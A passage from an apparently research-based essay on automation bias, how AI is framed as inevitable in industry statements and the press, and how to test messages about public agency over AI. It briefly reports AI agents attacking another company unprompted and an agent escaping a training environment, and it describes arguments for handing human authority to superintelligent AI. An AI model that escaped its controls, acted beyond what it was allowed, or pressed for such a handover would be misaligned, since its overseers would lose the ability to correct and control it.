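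Comparing everyone offered an AI with everyone offered a human avoids this problem, because people were assigned to the two groups at random. If delegating caused the full gaps in responsibility between people who delegated and people who didn't, the group offered an AI should have felt about 0.14 points less responsible on average, since more of them delegated and their gap was wider. But the published figures imply averages of about 3.85 for the group offered an AI and 3.83 for the group offered a human. So delegating probably reduced how responsible people felt by less than the gaps suggest, unless being offered an AI also made the people who turned it down feel more responsible.

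People can also make less effort around AI without thinking it is better. Nikolova and colleagues asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate three slogans for a health campaign, and randomly told them that either an AI or a human professional had written the slogans. People who were told it was an AI rated the same slogans lower, and were also 3.4 percentage points (about 13 per cent) less likely to offer a slogan of their own. Offering a slogan isn't oversight, but the result is a reason not to treat every loss of effort as a sign that people admire AI.

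### What makes people check more carefully

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, provides the clearest evidence for a remedy. Half of them earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, still less than half, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious.

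The researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which worked. In the checking rule, money increases what the person checking loses from an error, while feedback corrects her belief about how often the AI is wrong. Feedback alone should help if people check too little because they overrate the AI, but it may not if the reason is that they don't bear the losses. Giving some people only money and others only feedback would separate these explanations.

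Feedback is also much slower in most jobs. A lawyer who accepts a badly drafted clause from an AI may not discover the problem until a client sues years later.

An employer can get some feedback sooner by checking a sample. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends that students verify every reference an AI generates from memory, but only a quarter of the facts it extracts directly from papers, where errors are much rarer. This course advice is untested. For the insurance clerk, checking 250 of her 1,000 claims would cost $1,500. She would expect to find ten errors if the AI's error rate was 5 per cent and four if it was 2 per cent. Chance could obscure the difference, but she would have a much better basis for deciding whether to check the rest.

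However, a sample won't reveal the errors she misses. Her employer can estimate how many there are by planting errors among the AI's outputs, much as airports show security screeners fake images of weapons. If the clerk caught only 30 of 50 planted errors, her employer would learn that she catches about 60 per cent, not 80. Each check would then be worth $6, the same as it costs.

Planted errors might also keep people alert. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that finding a made-up reference had "snapped me out of it", though the researchers don't know how long the renewed attention lasts. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, since coders who easily spot a crash can still miss a silent defect.

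Changing what people see can help them check an AI even if their beliefs about AI stay the same. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI. When the AI's only help was the evidence it had found, shown alongside search results, they were right 79 per cent of the time on claims the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71 per cent for people without its help. On claims it had misjudged, they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent without its help. No other kind of help improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

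Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a list of steps may help someone check a sum, but a plausible case for a rare disease may only make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In the study by Jabbour and others, showing clinicians visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased advice.

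Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* notes that this takes effort. People have to do the task themselves every time, even when the AI is right, which loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The method therefore makes more sense for a cancer diagnosis than for a routine email.

Holding people accountable for errors should work much like paying them for accuracy, because it makes them bear more of the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Hüholt suggests testing whether tracing decisions back to the people who delegated them would keep those people from shifting responsibility. But accountability could backfire if an employer punishes mistakes more harshly when someone has overruled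 the AI. To protect her career, a doctor in that position might follow advice she thinks is wrong.

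## Tracing the beliefs to AI companies and the news

Anyone who blames companies and journalists for fatalism about AI needs to show that they often describe AI's course as inevitable, that people who hear this come to believe it, and that the belief makes people less willing to govern AI. Company leaders and newspapers have talked this way, although since September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also called for limits on AI's progress. There is very little evidence on whether such talk changes what the public believes or does. Experiments that vary whether AI's course is described as inevitable seem to be rare, if any exist.

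### What company leaders treat as settled

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing returns from beyond a black hole's event horizon, so the metaphor implies that nobody can turn back. He also called ChatGPT, in some sense, "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". The essay could therefore encourage belief in both superiority and inevitability, and researchers who used it in an experiment couldn't tell which belief had mattered. But Altman also wrote that society has to decide the broad bounds within which people use AI, so a reader could accept the whole essay and still want strict rules.

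Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, justifies building AI partly by what others would do if it didn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a claim about what one company, or one group of countries, can achieve by holding back. It doesn't follow that governments acting together couldn't stop AI. Similarly, a fisherman may be right that others will catch the fish he leaves, but that is usually a reason to set a quota for everyone.

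After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic similarly stressed the need for "democracies to keep the lead". In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Ben Rhodes (2026), a former adviser to President Obama, writes that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. Both say they couldn't stop even if they wanted to, because of a race with China. Rhodes calls this "the myth that we can do nothing". A citizen who believed all of it would conclude that whoever she wrote to would say someone else had to act, which might weaken her belief in collective action more than any forecast about AI's abilities.

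Complaints about slow government might have a similar effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But he wanted legislators to act faster. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

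### The calls to slow down

By autumn 2026, some of the same leaders were describing the pace of AI as a choice. Amodei wrote in September that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had become much better at helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

His plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

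But he does not want AI development to halt. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling a pause infeasible comes close to saying that AI development is inevitable, but readers can dispute the judgement that a pause is undesirable. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

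On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future, but that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

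| Speaker and date | What the speaker treats as settled | What the speaker leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Superintelligence is close and the takeoff has begun | The broad bounds on how people use it |
| Amodei, September 2026 | If careful companies hold back, others may build AI instead | How fast companies improve it |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Stopping or pausing development is infeasible | How carefully companies build AI and how governments regulate it |
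| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Companies must go on building smarter AI | How far AI exceeds people, and whether companies build superintelligence at all |

None of these four statements expresses a complete inevitability belief, because each leaves important decisions to people. But someone who sees only a headline may not learn about those decisions.

### The argument over handing power to AI

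People inside the industry sometimes go much further in private. In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" that AI will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people in the industry don't necessarily think this is good, but they "share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball rejects this consensus. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who said that "we cannot stop" superintelligence at this point and expected it to disempower humanity permanently, though he did not prefer that outcome.

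Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that refusing to hand over control is irrational once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. They compare handing over control to letting self-driving cars take over once statistics show that the cars are safer.

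Amodei called the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI "absurd". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. But Mills quotes Amodei as saying that people will often "want to stay in charge", even where AI would make better decisions. Someone who holds that view believes AI is superior and still wants people to keep control.

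Supporters of a handover want to give AI control because they think it is the better decision-maker, not out of despair. If the public reasoned the same way, belief in AI superiority would seriously threaten human control even if nobody felt helpless. But Williams describes handover as popular in AI circles around San Francisco and extremely unpopular with the general public. This fits the Pew finding that only 4 per cent of Americans want AI to play a big role in governing.

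Talk of a handover may make people more determined to restrain AI. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear such talk is fuelling a backlash. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, responded that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". This evidence is only anecdotal, but it favours the rival view that people see a stronger AI as more dangerous.

### Inevitability in the news

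Journalists have also presented AI as unavoidable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is uncertain. The newspapers also covered struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens, so their readers saw people fighting over the terms of something presented as inevitable.

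A survey can easily miss people who believe both that AI is inevitable and that its consequences are unpredictable. Before its experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked people in seven countries how predictable they thought AI's consequences were. Someone who had picked up both beliefs from newspapers would call the consequences unpredictable, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that she didn't think AI was inevitable.

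Studies of tone have the same limitation, because a reporter can be gloomy and still present AI as unstoppable, as in "chatbots will take over the office, and the staff will suffer". Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed three leading American daily newspapers and found that coverage tended to be cautious and to emphasise everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. Coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools, which suggests that companies have some influence over how good AI sounds.

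*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that danger and risk took up a larger share of AI coverage after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mentions of government agencies and people in leadership positions also increased. Readers may have learned from this that governments could do something about AI, or that they were failing to, but counts of mentions don't show which.

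Morris (2026), in *VET*, proposes classifying what people say about AI more precisely, by valence (how good or bad AI is), effectiveness (how capable it is) and trajectory (how fast it will improve, spread and affect society). Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* is one of her examples of hype, which combines positive valence, high effectiveness and a fast trajectory. Her scheme would help researchers distinguish beliefs about AI's superiority from beliefs about its benefits and harms, but it has no separate category for inevitability. For example, "AI will spread quickly unless parliament acts" and "AI will spread quickly whatever parliament does" have the same trajectory, though only the second describes the spread as inevitable.

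To find out how common each kind of statement is, researchers could use the method from *Contending Frames*, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Contending Frames* studied how often American news articles described AI as a competition, among other themes. CSET researchers first labelled a sample of 10,000 articles, then used what they learned to write searches for a collection of 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources, published between 2012 and 2020.

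To measure claims of inevitability, coders would need to record whether each article presents AI's course as fixed, as something people can change, or as neither. Searching only for the word "inevitable" would also count articles that reject the idea, such as *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, in which the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Coders should also record who is speaking, since journalists often quote predictions they don't share.

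### Does hearing it make people believe it?

Even if most articles described AI as inevitable, readers might not believe them. The closest test is an experiment that Obozintsev reported in a University of Delaware thesis written before ChatGPT. It used a "Pandora's box" frame, which presents a technology as threatening to get out of control. Combining this with a positive frame made people feel more positive about AI, but neither frame had any other discernible effect on their perceptions of AI or opinions about it. However, a single message is a weak treatment, and a technology that could get out of control isn't necessarily inevitable, because people could choose not to develop it.

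Paying attention to AI doesn't seem to determine whether people support rules for it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a model of which survey answers help predict others. People's interest in AI and their searches for information about it helped predict whether they were aware of European Union regulation, but did not directly predict whether they supported legal rules. Their views on whether current regulation was adequate predicted support much better. These are correlations, and the researchers measured attention to AI in general, so the results don't separate people who read that AI is unstoppable from people who read that parliament is about to restrict it.

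Several writers assert a stronger effect. The Conversation (2026) published an essay in January arguing that misleading metaphors about AI create "false inevitability" and weaken regulation. Morris argues that hype may keep the public from criticising AI and developing rules to limit its harms, while stories of doom may cause people to reject safe and useful technologies. Neither argument is based on measuring people before and after they encountered such messages. Morris's two predictions also depend on whether AI sounds good or bad, as in the experiments on regulation, not on whether it sounds inevitable.

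A study of German students suggests that their "AI resignation" comes partly from hearing that AI is inevitable, but it didn't vary what the students heard. The experiments on political engagement varied how many jobs people were told AI would destroy or create, which people can see as a matter of choice. The British story about a state that had become dependent on AI came closer to testing inevitability, but the AI in it also made errors, so readers' answers can't show how people react to inevitability alone.

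A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Everyone would read the same article about companies adopting AI, covering its abilities, benefits and harms. One randomly chosen group would also read "This will happen whatever governments decide", another would read "How far this goes depends on what governments decide", and a third would read neither. The researchers would then measure collective efficacy, support for strict rules and the belief that AI adoption is inevitable.

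In a hypothetical result, 30 per cent of people who read neither sentence believe AI's course is inevitable, compared with 50 per cent of those told that it is. Support for strict rules is 70 per cent in the first group and 68 per cent in the second. If the sentence affected support only by changing this belief, support must have fallen by 10 percentage points (2 ÷ 0.2) among the fifth of people whose minds it changed.

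But the sentence might also make AI more frightening. If fear alone raised support by 1 point overall, and support still fell by 2 points, the belief must have lowered it by 3 points overall, or 15 points among the people the sentence convinced. The researchers would therefore need to measure perceived threat as well. They would also need more than 8,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an overall fall of 2 points, which may be one reason such experiments are hard to find.

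One sentence can't reproduce the effect of years of headlines. To study that effect, researchers could randomly assign people to follow one of two news sources for six months, and pay them to do it. One source would regularly present events in AI as inevitable, and the other would present the same events as matters of choice. Researchers could measure beliefs after three months and support for rules after six, to see whether a change in belief came first. An ordinary panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly without assigning what they read, would be cheaper. But people who already feel powerless may choose gloomier news, and a panel study could not fully separate that tendency from the effect of the news itself.

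### Who benefits from calling AI inevitable

Critics argue on political grounds, independently of these experiments, that if people think AI's course is fixed, they will debate how to adapt to it instead of whether to allow it, and the companies building it will face less resistance. According to the University of Manchester, Magalhães says journalists have served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. He accepts that those companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, but thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

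Karpf argues that emerging technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation changes what is profitable by rewarding some uses and punishing others. He points out that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

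However, a speaker's interests can't show whether a forecast is true. In June, before the pacing essays, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. Critics can therefore find a commercial motive whether a company says AI can't be stopped or says the government should restrain it. They have a better case if they show that a speaker changes the forecast to suit the audience, for example by telling investors that growth is certain and legislators that a small rule would destroy it.

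People who make these forecasts can also be sincere. The employee Teslo quotes sounded resigned and said he mainly feared that everyone might die, which is an odd thing to say if he was promoting his company's products. Sincere forecasts can still be wrong. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture at Harvard, Ball (2026) argued that people who hold the silent consensus have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. He said that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. In a note to the published lecture, Ball says he is speaking for himself and not necessarily for OpenAI.

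The best defence of inevitability talk is that competition does limit what any one company can do. Whether competition makes a race inevitable depends on what each company stands to gain. In the invented example below, companies A and B face the same choice, to race or to pace themselves, and the numbers show how good each result is for company A.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4 | 0 |
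| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

A does best by matching B's choice to pace or race. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will pace, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A should therefore pace only if *p* is above two-thirds. Executives who keep telling one another that nobody can stop the race could lower *p* below that level and so cause the race they predict. In this case, the critics are right that calling the race inevitable takes away a choice.

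If racing while B paces is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Greater trust between the companies won't help. A forecast that both will race is correct as long as the rules stay the same. But a government could impose a penalty worth 3 on any company that races. Racing would then be worth 2 if B paced and −1 if B raced, so pacing would be better in both cases.

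Amodei's plan addresses both situations. Embedded evaluators would give each company more reason to believe that the others were pacing themselves, and legislation could make racing less profitable. No single government can penalise companies everywhere, but there has been some international movement. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

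### Technologies that people held back

People have restrained technologies with obvious uses before. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists technologies that people have slowed or avoided, including nuclear power, human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that such restraint has been more common than people tend to assume. People may underestimate it partly because they use widespread technologies every day and seldom think about the ones that didn't spread.

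Lists of successes can mislead too. To know how often restraint works, we would need to count all the serious attempts, including failures, and look at technologies about as profitable and as useful in war as AI. Human cloning is a weak comparison because few people stood to make a fortune from it.

Two cases from the 1970s show what the critics and their opponents each get right. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely held off until the following year, when those at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety conditions and the research resumed. This pause resembles Amodei's pacing more than a ban, and the biologists faced much less commercial pressure than AI companies do. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but secretly ran a huge programme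 to develop them. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so other countries could not easily check whether it was complying.

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison for belief in superiority. Morris points out that they have spread much more slowly than people first predicted, even though they have better safety records than human drivers. She attributes the delay partly to regulation, and partly to public worries about jobs and demands that the cars meet a higher standard than people do. So a machine can outperform humans without the public giving up control of it. But Morris also mentions that people misunderstand the cars' safety records, so many of those who resisted the cars may not have believed that they drove better than humans.

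At least one company has also paused during the AI race. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. This suggests that competition leaves companies some choice. However, a company willing to accept a competitive disadvantage for a short time may not be able to sustain it for years, and Altman and Brockman argue that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

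## Testing messages about what people can change

Campaigners could use cases like these to persuade people that they can still change how AI develops. If people stay out of AI politics because they feel powerless, that message should make them more active. Researchers have tested dozens of messages about AI since 2022, but most of the published results show which harms people find most compelling. They don't show that telling people they can change AI makes them feel more able to do so, or more likely to act.

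### What the FrameWorks Institute asked

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute's guide to wording for campaigners and experts, draws on the most relevant research. FrameWorks is an American nonprofit that advises such groups on communication, so it has some interest in finding that wording matters. It mentions project partners but names no outside funder.

In a methods supplement published in May 2026, the FrameWorks Institute describes three survey experiments, with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned people either to read one short message for at least 30 seconds or to be in a control group that read nothing. They tested 6 messages in the first experiment, 12 in the second and 14 in the third.

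The second experiment came closest to testing a way to make people feel less powerless. One message was that companies put profit above the public interest and that nobody holds them to account. Another combined almost the same complaint with a description of a future in which "we make collective decisions about how AI is developed". Comparing the two would show whether bad news has a different effect when it comes with something people can do together. Such a difference might explain why bad news about jobs seemed to discourage people in one study of political engagement but not in another.

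Afterwards, people rated statements about whether the government, corporations or "we, as a society" could reduce AI's bias. The statements about society measure collective efficacy, while the others measure what the researchers call proxy efficacy, or confidence that someone else will get the result. Measuring these separately makes sense because a message that made people trust companies to fix bias might also make them see less need for laws. People also rated policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI causes harm.

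All the efficacy statements are about bias. Someone could believe that society can make hiring software fairer and still think that nobody can stop companies from building superintelligence.

The institute published effects for only seven of the 32 messages, and only on how well people understood AI. Two messages about the people who build and run AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4 and 6.2 per cent compared with the control group. The largest effect was a 7.2 per cent rise in agreement that biased AI causes harm. The supplement gives no effects on efficacy or policy support, so we can't tell whether any message changed either.

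Even a published rise in efficacy would be hard to interpret, because the FrameWorks control group read nothing. The control group in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues also read nothing, and all three speeches, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by a similar amount. Since the speeches made opposing arguments, the rise may have come simply from thinking about AI and politics. FrameWorks would have needed a placebo text to rule out the same explanation.

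The surveys are also old, though their exact dates are unclear. The supplement dates them to between July 2022 and March 2023, but it also describes choosing messages for them after group discussions in August 2023, so some of these dates must be wrong. One message in the third experiment mentions ChatGPT, so that experiment came after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The researchers counted "AI does not need human input" as a misconception, which was a safer judgement before companies released agents that can work for hours by themselves.

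### Thirty-two chances to succeed

A researcher who tests many messages will probably find some that seem to work even if none of them do. FrameWorks treated an effect as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a message with no effect would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If 32 messages had no effect on any of four outcomes (the three kinds of efficacy and policy support), about six of the 128 comparisons would still be significant by chance, and about three of those would be in the direction campaigners hope for. FrameWorks also considered "marginal" effects, with p-values below 0.10, and including them would double these numbers. It describes no correction for the number of comparisons.

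The comparisons within each experiment also share a control group. If that group happened to be unusually pessimistic, many messages would seem to raise efficacy at once.

Small groups make this problem worse. If the groups were equal in size, about 225 people read each message, and a difference between groups would have to be at least 0.18 standard deviations to be significant. Suppose a message really raises collective efficacy by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect that news about AI's energy use had on support for regulation. An experiment this small would detect that increase less than one time in five, and any significant estimate of it would be nearly twice the true effect or more.

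One remedy is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, but with 128 comparisons this would also rule out most real effects. Retesting the most promising message on new people is usually better. A message with no effect has a 1 in 40 chance of producing a significant rise in one test, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two.

### Does it help to say that AI isn't human?

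In August 2026 the FrameWorks Institute turned its findings into a toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*. The toolkit advises them to distinguish AI explicitly from human thinking because this "reduces fatalism and fear". It gives no data for this claim, and the institute's other publications offer only weak support.

In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read a definition of it and answered the same questions again. Their understanding improved, and 21 per cent said their understanding had changed. But everyone read a definition, so without a comparison group, some may have changed their answers just because they had more time to think. According to the FrameWorks Institute, people in focus groups and interviews who had argued that AI could take over were "seemingly reassured" to read that it isn't conscious. Their reaction is a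 reason to run an experiment on fatalism, although it isn't itself a measure of fatalism.

FrameWorks ran something close to that experiment in its first survey. One group read that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data. A second group read the same sentence with an added clause about AI lacking human awareness or consciousness. Both groups then answered the efficacy questions. If the clause reduces fatalism, the second group should have had more confidence that society can reduce bias in AI. FrameWorks could check this with data it already has.

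Telling people that AI isn't conscious may also affect fear and fatalism differently. It may calm them and so make them see less need for rules, as the rival view predicts. But they may still feel that AI can't be controlled, since things without consciousness, such as floods, can be hard to control. The institute warns that the message might also make people think AI is objective and free of error, which would give them less reason to check its work.

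### Which harms people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which of AI's harms would make people act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and openly argue that the public needs mobilising, so they were looking for messages that campaigners could use.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them using maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

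This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them works better than no message. Suppose 7 per cent of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 6 per cent after a message about jobs and 2 per cent after one about extinction. The jobs message would probably rank first, even though both messages made people less likely to sign. So the result doesn't contradict Granulo and colleagues' finding that people were less willing to engage after reading about job losses than after reading about job creation.

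The focus groups may help explain powerlessness. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A warehouse worker who thinks this way may be worried about his job and confident in himself, yet never think of asking for a law. He may need to hear about something workers could win together, but none of the 18 messages was designed to test such an appeal.

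People's predictions about what will move them can also be wrong. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial of over 350,000 Facebook users in Britain. People had said they would prefer gentle, polite messages about the climate. In the trial, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*.

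A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, went further by offering people a real petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the preregistered trial. In March 2026, 3,467 adults read about different harms, and their willingness to act varied with the harm. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The lab had earlier sought money for such research in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* on Manifund, where it listed the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders.

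The top harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the lab set it at 100 and scaled the others to match, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed the petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't report how signing varied with the harm they had read about.

Extinction came last in both studies, perhaps because it makes people feel powerless, as the post suggests. But people may also think it unlikely or too distant to worry about. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of thinking about death and exponential growth, but acknowledge they have no direct experimental evidence for this. To test the powerlessness explanation, researchers could add the same realistic remedy to a message about extinction and a message about jobs. If the explanation is right, the remedy should help the extinction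 message more than the jobs message.

### What a dial test can't show

In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a speech or script, so researchers can see which lines they like. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of dial-test focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Engagious doesn't name a client or publish the number of participants or their scores.

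In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risks. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

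However, Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The second round also took place two weeks or more after the first. Any of these differences could have made the script more persuasive. Even a properly controlled dial test would only measure how people reacted to each line as they heard it, not whether they felt more able to influence AI or what they did after going home.

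The groups' doubts are more useful than their approval, because many were about whether rules would work. Some liberals expected companies to ignore regulations or government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men thought that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives also preferred specific measures, such as a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, to "more regulation". A specific measure may make it easier to imagine government succeeding, and researchers could test this by measuring perceived efficacy after people see each version of the message.

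### When the future really is open

Granulo suggests that people should hear that democratic choices can shape AI. He bases this on his finding that people's beliefs about AI "are not fixed", as he put it in a release from the University of Vienna. His team's experiments suggest that a short text can change what people expect AI to do to jobs, but they didn't test a text about democratic choice.

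The closest evidence is mixed. Battiston and colleagues tested a balanced speech that called AI's effects uncertain. It made people less willing to sign a petition but raised demand for government intervention by 4 percentage points. But people can't necessarily change an outcome just because it is uncertain, as with next month's weather. If campaigners say only that AI's future is open, meaning that people can decide it, their audience may think they mean that nobody knows what will happen.

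A message about choice also has to be true, which depends on who makes the decision and how the public can influence them.

| Message | When it is accurate | When it is mere reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| "Your town can refuse this data centre." | The council or voters have yet to decide | The permit is final, or the state can overrule the town |
| "Parliament can make companies test their AI." | The companies do business in the country, and lawmakers could realistically pass such a law | Ministers have already ruled it out, and the message doesn't say how to change their minds |
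| "People design AI, so we can change it." | Readers have some hold over the designers, for example through the law | A few executives decide, and readers have no way to influence them |
| "AI's future is not predetermined." | The message goes on to name a choice that is still open | It stops there |

The third message resembles FrameWorks' advice to emphasise the people behind AI. It corrects the idea that AI builds itself, but someone who learns that engineers at a few companies control AI may feel no more powerful than before.

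*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives examples of public pressure both succeeding and failing. In a small town in Pennsylvania, a petition with over 1,800 signatures stopped a proposed data centre. In Britain, 89 per cent of people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, but the government's AI bill has stalled. The post also cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that ordinary citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on what government did. It argues that voters have more power once an issue decides elections, but accepts that years of public pressure for gun control have not produced the laws campaigners wanted.

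So campaigners can accurately tell people that they can stop some local projects. Whether people can get strong national rules is less certain, and a message that promised this would reassure them by overstating their chances. An honest message would include the condition, for example "We can win this law if enough voters make it a priority". This could encourage people to join in, which would make the law more likely to pass. But if campaigners promise success and nothing changes, their supporters may end up more resigned than before.

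### How to test a message

A campaign group or a researcher could test a message about what people can change in five steps.

1. Write two versions with the same facts about AI, and add to one of them a true statement about what people can still change. Give a third group a text of similar length on another subject.
2. Choose one main comparison and one main outcome, and file the plan before collecting any data.
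3. Offer everyone a real action inside the survey, such as signing a petition, and record who takes it in each group.
4. Measure collective efficacy and perceived threat after the action, so that the questions can't influence it.
5. Contact everyone again after two months, repeat the questions and offer a different action.

If both efficacy and action rise, feeling powerless was probably part of what held people back. If efficacy rises but action doesn't, something else is stopping people, perhaps a lack of time or of interest in AI. If action rises but efficacy doesn't, the message may have worked by making people angry. If perceived threat and action both fall, the message has reassured people instead of mobilising them.

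To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in signing from 10 to 13 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,770 people in each group. Battiston and colleagues managed to question only about a quarter of their participants a second time. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with about 7,000 people per group to detect an effect of the same size two months later.
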